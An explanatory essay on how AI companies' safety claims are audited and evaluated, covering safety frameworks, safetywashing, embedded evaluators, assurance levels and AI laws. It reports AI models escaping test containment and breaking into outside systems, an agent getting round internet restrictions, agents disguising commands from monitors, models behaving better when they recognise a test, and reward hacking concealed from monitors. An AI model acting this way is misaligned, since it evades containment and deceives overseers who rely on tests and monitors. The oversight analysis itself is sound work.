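A clearing house would still need some way to make a company act. Software researchers could threaten to publish the details of a flaw, but nobody could responsibly carry out that threat with a jailbreak that helps people make chemical weapons. The clearing house could instead publish the name of the model and the number of days the company had left the flaw unrepaired. That would embarrass a company whose customers cared, but most of the people at risk from such a weapon would not be its customers.

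## Audits and evaluations of AI companies' safety claims, 2023–2026

Publicising a flaw that a company hasn't fixed embarrasses the company only if its customers care. Governments and large customers could instead ask for evidence that a model is safe before it goes into use. The leading AI companies already publish much that looks like evidence. A safety framework is a company's policy on which safeguards it will require once its models reach a given level of ability. A system card, published with a model, reports the model's test results. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

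An outsider can check some of the claims in these documents, but usually only with something the company hasn't published. The table lists typical claims in simplified wording.

| Document | Typical claim | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | "We add safeguard X before releasing a model that can do Y" | The test results for Y, and proof that X was running on release day |
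| System card | "The model refused 99% of harmful requests" | The same version of the model, the requests and the grading rules |
| Safety case | "Training did not reward the model for deceiving us" | Training records and the people who can explain them |

Companies mostly check their own safety claims. The industry's Frontier Model Forum describes a process in which internal teams assess first what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are adequate, bringing in outsiders "where appropriate". Companies have also made voluntary promises that nobody enforces. Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, cites a study that used public information to score 16 companies that had made safety commitments to the White House. The average score was about half of the maximum (Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*), though some companies may have done more than they disclosed.

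### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and for the first time treated a model as having "high" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that the release broke California's new AI law, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) at that capability level, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

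OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, which it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

The charge was possible only because OpenAI had published a rule specific enough to break. A general statement such as "we take safety seriously" would not have allowed it. The dispute was over the rule's wording. OpenAI's own documents clearly show a breach if the Midas Project's reading is right, but under OpenAI's reading, whether it broke the rule depends on how long the model can work alone, which someone would have to measure. A company that interprets its own ambiguous rule after building the model has a reason to prefer the lenient reading, even if it is sincere.

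### Safetywashing

Accurate test scores can still mislead. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title to mean presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety. The researchers combined each model's results on tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, for dozens of language models. They then calculated how closely those scores correlated with the same models' results on safety benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models.

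Many of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. If a safety score has a correlation of 0.9 with capability, then capability accounts for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the variation in that score between models, so a company could raise its "safety" score simply by building a bigger model. The pattern was different on other benchmarks, such as one that measures knowledge useful for making weapons, where more capable models did worse on safety because they knew more.

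A benchmark can still be useful when the correlation is high, because a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users, whatever caused the improvement. The problem arises when a company offers the score as evidence of special work on safety, or when funders pay for safety research to achieve improvements that ordinary progress would have delivered anyway.

Later experiments found that a good score on a safety test may also fail to carry over to other situations. Hochberg describes a study at Anthropic in which models learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved more widely. After standard safety training, they behaved well in tests that resembled a chat but remained misaligned when they worked as agents. A system card that reported only the chat tests would have been accurate, but it would have reassured readers about models that were still misaligned.

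### What outside evaluators get

A third-party evaluation is a test of an AI model or company by an organisation other than the developer. The developer invites these testers, unlike researchers who report flaws without being asked. OpenAI has had outsiders run their own tests of dangerous abilities, review its methods, and try its models on real tasks in their fields.

Most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Companies that give assessors more access usually do so under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public.

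Some evaluators get no access to a model before release, others get less than a week, and a few have had more than 20 working days. An evaluator with a week can run existing tests but will struggle to design an attack for that particular model.

Evaluators depend on AI companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would forbid payment that depends on the findings, but it would not forbid companies from paying evaluators. More than 100 people signed it, including several heads of testing organisations.

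**Publication.** The same letter proposes letting companies black out only sensitive information, and only for a limited time. It also calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

The Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, has written some of these conditions into a standard called AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out loopholes in it. The standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under test, but are not expressly barred from being under its control. The standard also can't stop evaluators from worrying about being invited back. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), describes how often the same people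 and donors appear across these organisations and the AI industry. Much of the money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI.

These ties are a reason for suspicion, but they don't show that any evaluator has softened a result. Working at an AI company also teaches people where to look for problems. Comparing what evaluators with and without ties report about the same model could show whether the ties matter. The worry that evaluators will soften results so that they are invited back is harder to dismiss, because it applies even to those with no other ties. The laboratories that certified software had the same weakness.

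UK AISI considers the science of AI evaluation too immature for an independent evaluation to establish that a system is "safe", but thinks such evaluations can still verify particular claims and push companies to put more effort into safety.

### Whether companies act on the findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) tracked what happened after outsiders reported a problem. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and extracted 1,120 findings. They used the companies' own frameworks to classify 211 of these as evidence of a credible safety hazard in an identifiable model or company.

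| | Findings |
|---|---|
| Met the researchers' criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Company publicly documented a specific, proportionate response and credited the finding | 25 (14%) |
| No such response on record | 154 (86%) |

Governments took up 40 of the 211 hazards in some form of policy, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% is the share of findings without a public, attributed response, and the share that companies ignored may be much smaller. If a company quietly retrained its model, or added a filter without saying why, the finding would still count among the 154. Anthropic's count of patched flaws had the same problem. Stephen Casper, the report's first author, also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing* and signed the Forum's letter, so he already favoured stronger oversight. Even so, outsiders cannot test a repair that was never disclosed, and a customer reading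 the public record could confirm a repair for only about one significant finding in seven.

### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming (covertly working against their developers), thinks this is too late and too narrow. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm". Companies use new models internally for months, so a misaligned one could do damage before any customer sees it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that much of the risk depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. A model may also recognise a test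 and behave better than usual.

Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Leaders of several AI companies endorsed the idea in September 2026. Apollo stood to gain from the idea and has since got some of the work, but the argument for embedded evaluators does not depend on who does the evaluating.

Five days before Apollo made its case, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) had stated the main objection in its title. An evaluator can spend a year inside a company and learn nothing that would change anyone's mind. Access produces evidence only when someone has stated a claim and then looked for what would refute it.

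Apollo Research's own proposal, *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), partly addresses this. It sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the measures that align or control it or its successors. The right-hand column gives an example of a result that would count against each claim.

| Claim | What would count against it |
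|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training episodes in which subversion earned a reward |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | A realistic test that does |
| The model never attempted subversion during internal use | One attempt in the company's logs |
| Monitors would detect reasoning about subversion | Planted examples that the monitors miss |

Evaluators could disprove any of these claims, but they could not prove the third. If the logs show no attempt, either none occurred or none was recorded, so confidence in the third claim depends on how well the fourth has withstood testing.

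On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo sent six people for four months to examine these claims. METR, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do on their own, was to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial, error and reward. Transluce is another evaluator. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

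According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information but may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights. They are useful because readers can at least see where there is a gap.

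Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but pointed out that on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access, while these evaluators get access only to what each assessment needs. OpenAI chose the evaluators and agreed the scope. A first pilot would be hard to run any other way, but a company that chooses what outsiders examine can steer them away from its weakest point without falsifying anything.

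### Four levels of assurance

An audit report means little unless readers know how deeply the auditors looked. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and roughly estimated their costs.

| Level | Time and access | Could detect | Would miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests one system from outside, plus some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious failures of safeguards | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
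| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal records, staff interviews, partial access to how models work | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked results | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
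| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident hardware and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Evasion methods nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommended AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, only AAL-1 was practical, and a few assessments had reached it, including METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. AAL-4 did not yet exist in any form.

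Audits at the low levels can lead to what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which the auditors are right about the part they examined but readers take the result as a verdict on the whole company. An audit might find excellent safeguards on a public chatbot without examining a more powerful internal model that has none. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI lasts long enough for AAL-2 and includes training records, but it covers only subversion, so it won't establish, for instance, whether a spy could steal the model.

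Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments and would benefit if companies had to buy them. The levels still help counter that interest, because buyers can use them to learn in advance what the cheaper audits can't find.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks. The models escaped the test environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers. An internal research model that was unavailable to customers was mainly responsible. According to Hochberg, OpenAI realised its own models were behind the break-in only after Hugging Face had publicly announced it.

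Other companies had similar failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had left them connected to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. In a test by UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 interfered with a real software project, though the institute said this caused no harm.

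None of this shows that the safeguards on public chatbots failed. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and UK AISI had also turned off the safeguards against cyberattacks. People had spent thousands of hours attacking such filters. With the filters off, security depended on containment, the barrier between the model and the rest of the world, and in OpenAI's case the break-in was the first convincing test of that barrier. An AAL-1 audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed the problem, since neither the model nor the barrier was part of them.

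An outsider also noticed the problem first, at least in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI then published a technical report and cooperated with an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a research organisation that works on controlling AI. The investigators found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts examined, although OpenAI said this had not affected the logs its monitors use. OpenAI was less open about another incident. Hochberg cites press reports that its agents had taken over an obscure German forum and that its leaders had known about this for weeks before the public did.

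On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, and the company paused training of its most capable models. In November OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

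This is much closer to a real test than a policy document would be. Timing could disprove the claim "within 35 seconds", and a strong model is a more realistic attacker than an auditor with a checklist. But OpenAI runs the tests, and outsiders would have to learn about failures from OpenAI. Also, unlike the airport testers, a model that wanted to escape would have a reason not to report the best hole it found, so OpenAI needs another check on the model, such as planting known holes and counting how many it reports.

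### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception might behave well in the test and differently afterwards. Airport screeners who were warned about covert testers in advance could do the same.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported signs that models were aware of being tested in 1–2% of cases for Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early 2025 model, and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. These are different models, so the figures do not measure growth in one line of products. More troublingly, the paper reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested and fell when they strengthened it. This suggests that awareness was partly causing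 the good behaviour.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the cases it believes are real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of the tests, evaluators will see misbehaviour in 4% of tests. If a later version recognises 90%, they will see it in 0.5%, and the company can report an eightfold improvement although the model is as dangerous as before.

When UK AISI replayed its July incident, newer Claude models attacked the software project less often but said more often that they were being tested, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the test. Evaluators can look for evidence that is harder to fake, such as what happens inside the model or how it behaved in ordinary use, but both require more access than testers of a finished product usually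 get.

### Harms too rare or too grave to wait for

Even a model that never recognised a test could pass thousands of them and still be unsafe. If testers see no failures in *n* independent trials, they can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a model goes badly wrong less than once in 100,000 tasks, they would need around 300,000 trials without a failure. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, that rate would still allow up to ten failures a day. This may be acceptable if the failures are rude answers, but not if they help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody can wait for casualty figures to find out whether a model is safe, in the way that Visa can wait for its fraud losses.

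Testers therefore study substitutes, such as whether the model knows enough to help. Realistic substitutes can be expensive. One evaluator told Axios that his team would have to buy details of serious unpublished flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, to test responsibly whether models can exploit them. He said they would be competing with the Russian and North Korean governments for those details. An AI company suggested that its model could find some flaws on the open internet instead, which looks unwise after the incidents of that summer.

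A safety case splits one untestable claim into several that people can test. For example, if a monitor misses 1 dangerous action in 100 and the containment fails 1 time in 100, together they should let through 1 in 10,000, but only if the failures are independent. A model able to get past the containment may also be better at fooling the monitor, in which case the true figure could be close to 1 in 100.

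### Penalties that may teach concealment

In a November 2026 paper, Hochberg argues that withholding a model's reward during training when a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to hide the cheating rather than stop. He compares this to the way the immune system kills the tumour cells it can recognise and leaves the ones it can't to multiply.

In his model, an AI agent earns a reward of 1 for completing a task. Cheating costs it *k*, and hiding the cheating costs a further *c*. The monitor catches open cheating with probability *d*<sub>O</sub> and concealed cheating with the lower probability *d*<sub>K</sub>. Once there is a penalty, concealment pays better than open cheating when

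*d*<sub>O</sub> − *d*<sub>K</sub> > *c*.

On a task that can't be solved honestly, the penalty stops the cheating altogether only if

*d*<sub>K</sub> > 1 − *c* − *k*.

In an invented example, the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, *k* and *c* are each 0.05, and honest work requires an effort of 0.3.

| What the agent does | Average payoff before the penalty | Average payoff after |
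|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a solvable task | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Open cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Giving up on an unsolvable task | 0 | 0 |

Before the penalty, the agent cheats openly on every task. Afterwards, if it can tell which tasks are solvable, it does those honestly and cheats secretly on the rest. To stop the secret cheating, the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of it. If a fifth of the tasks are unsolvable, the penalty reduces cheating from 100% of tasks to 20%, but the share of tasks the monitor flags falls from 90% to 6%.

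A second monitor, which the developer never uses in training, could reveal the difference. If it catches 80% of concealed cheating, it will flag 16% of tasks, compared with the first monitor's 6%. This works only if the second monitor is better at spotting what the first misses. Hochberg also suggests removing the flaw that rewards cheating, or rewarding an agent for honestly reporting that a task is impossible. Rewarding such reports is relevant to the July incident, because 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI has since said it will do so.

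The argument is plausible, but Hochberg's data do not show the effect he describes. He reanalysed 266 training runs from other researchers' experiments on penalising models for apparent deception. In these runs, penalties were associated with fewer models that passed the visible tests far more often than the full set, a sign that a model might be gaming the visible tests. This happened in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty and 13 of 90 at the heaviest penalty. The data do support his narrower warning about trusting a monitor's score. Of 67 runs that looked clean on two versions of the deception score, 33 had a gap of more than 10 percentage points between pass rates on the visible and full tests.

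OpenAI leaves rewards unchanged for training examples that its misalignment monitors flag, because penalizing those examples could teach the model to evade the monitors. This makes the monitors more trustworthy.

### What the law requires

By autumn 2026, California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Most of the laws already passed require something less than an audit.

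| Law or proposal | Position in December 2026 | Main requirement | Test or document? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days | Document |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Document |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Depends on the audit |
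| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Developers must submit if the Commission decides to evaluate a model | Test, when the Commission uses the power |
| Bills in the US Congress | Not law | Government evaluations and power to block dangerous models | Test |

A duty to publish still has some value. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law only because California requires companies to follow their frameworks, and incident reports reveal failures that a company might prefer to keep private. But a company can comply by publishing an undemanding framework. Brundage and colleagues also note that the California and New York laws only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and do not cover harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

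The penalties vary too. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act applies to developers with revenue above $500 million, so the fine would be less than 0.2% of a company's annual revenue. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict sales of the model. A company deciding whether to pay for real protection or risk being caught without it would take the EU's penalties more seriously.

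Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor who only confirms that the company has a framework and keeps records would repeat the weakness of SOC 2 reports. One who reruns the company's tests and compares the audited model with the one in use could find that a claim is false.

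The EU's power has not yet produced a public result. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after their agents broke into other systems during tests. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the EU could examine a finished chatbot but not the kind of internal model that attacked Hugging Face.

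The White House moved against state regulation with an executive order in December 2025 (Tech Policy Press). Members of Congress have proposed three major bills. An article in Fortune (2026) argued that one of them, the FRONTIER Act, would turn independent verification into a profession and give insurers a basis for pricing the risk. But the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

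Somebody would also have to test the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit standards body for the industry, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. National agencies had the same power under the Common Criteria but were very reluctant to use it. A new body might do better if it regularly gave auditors systems with known faults and published how many they found.
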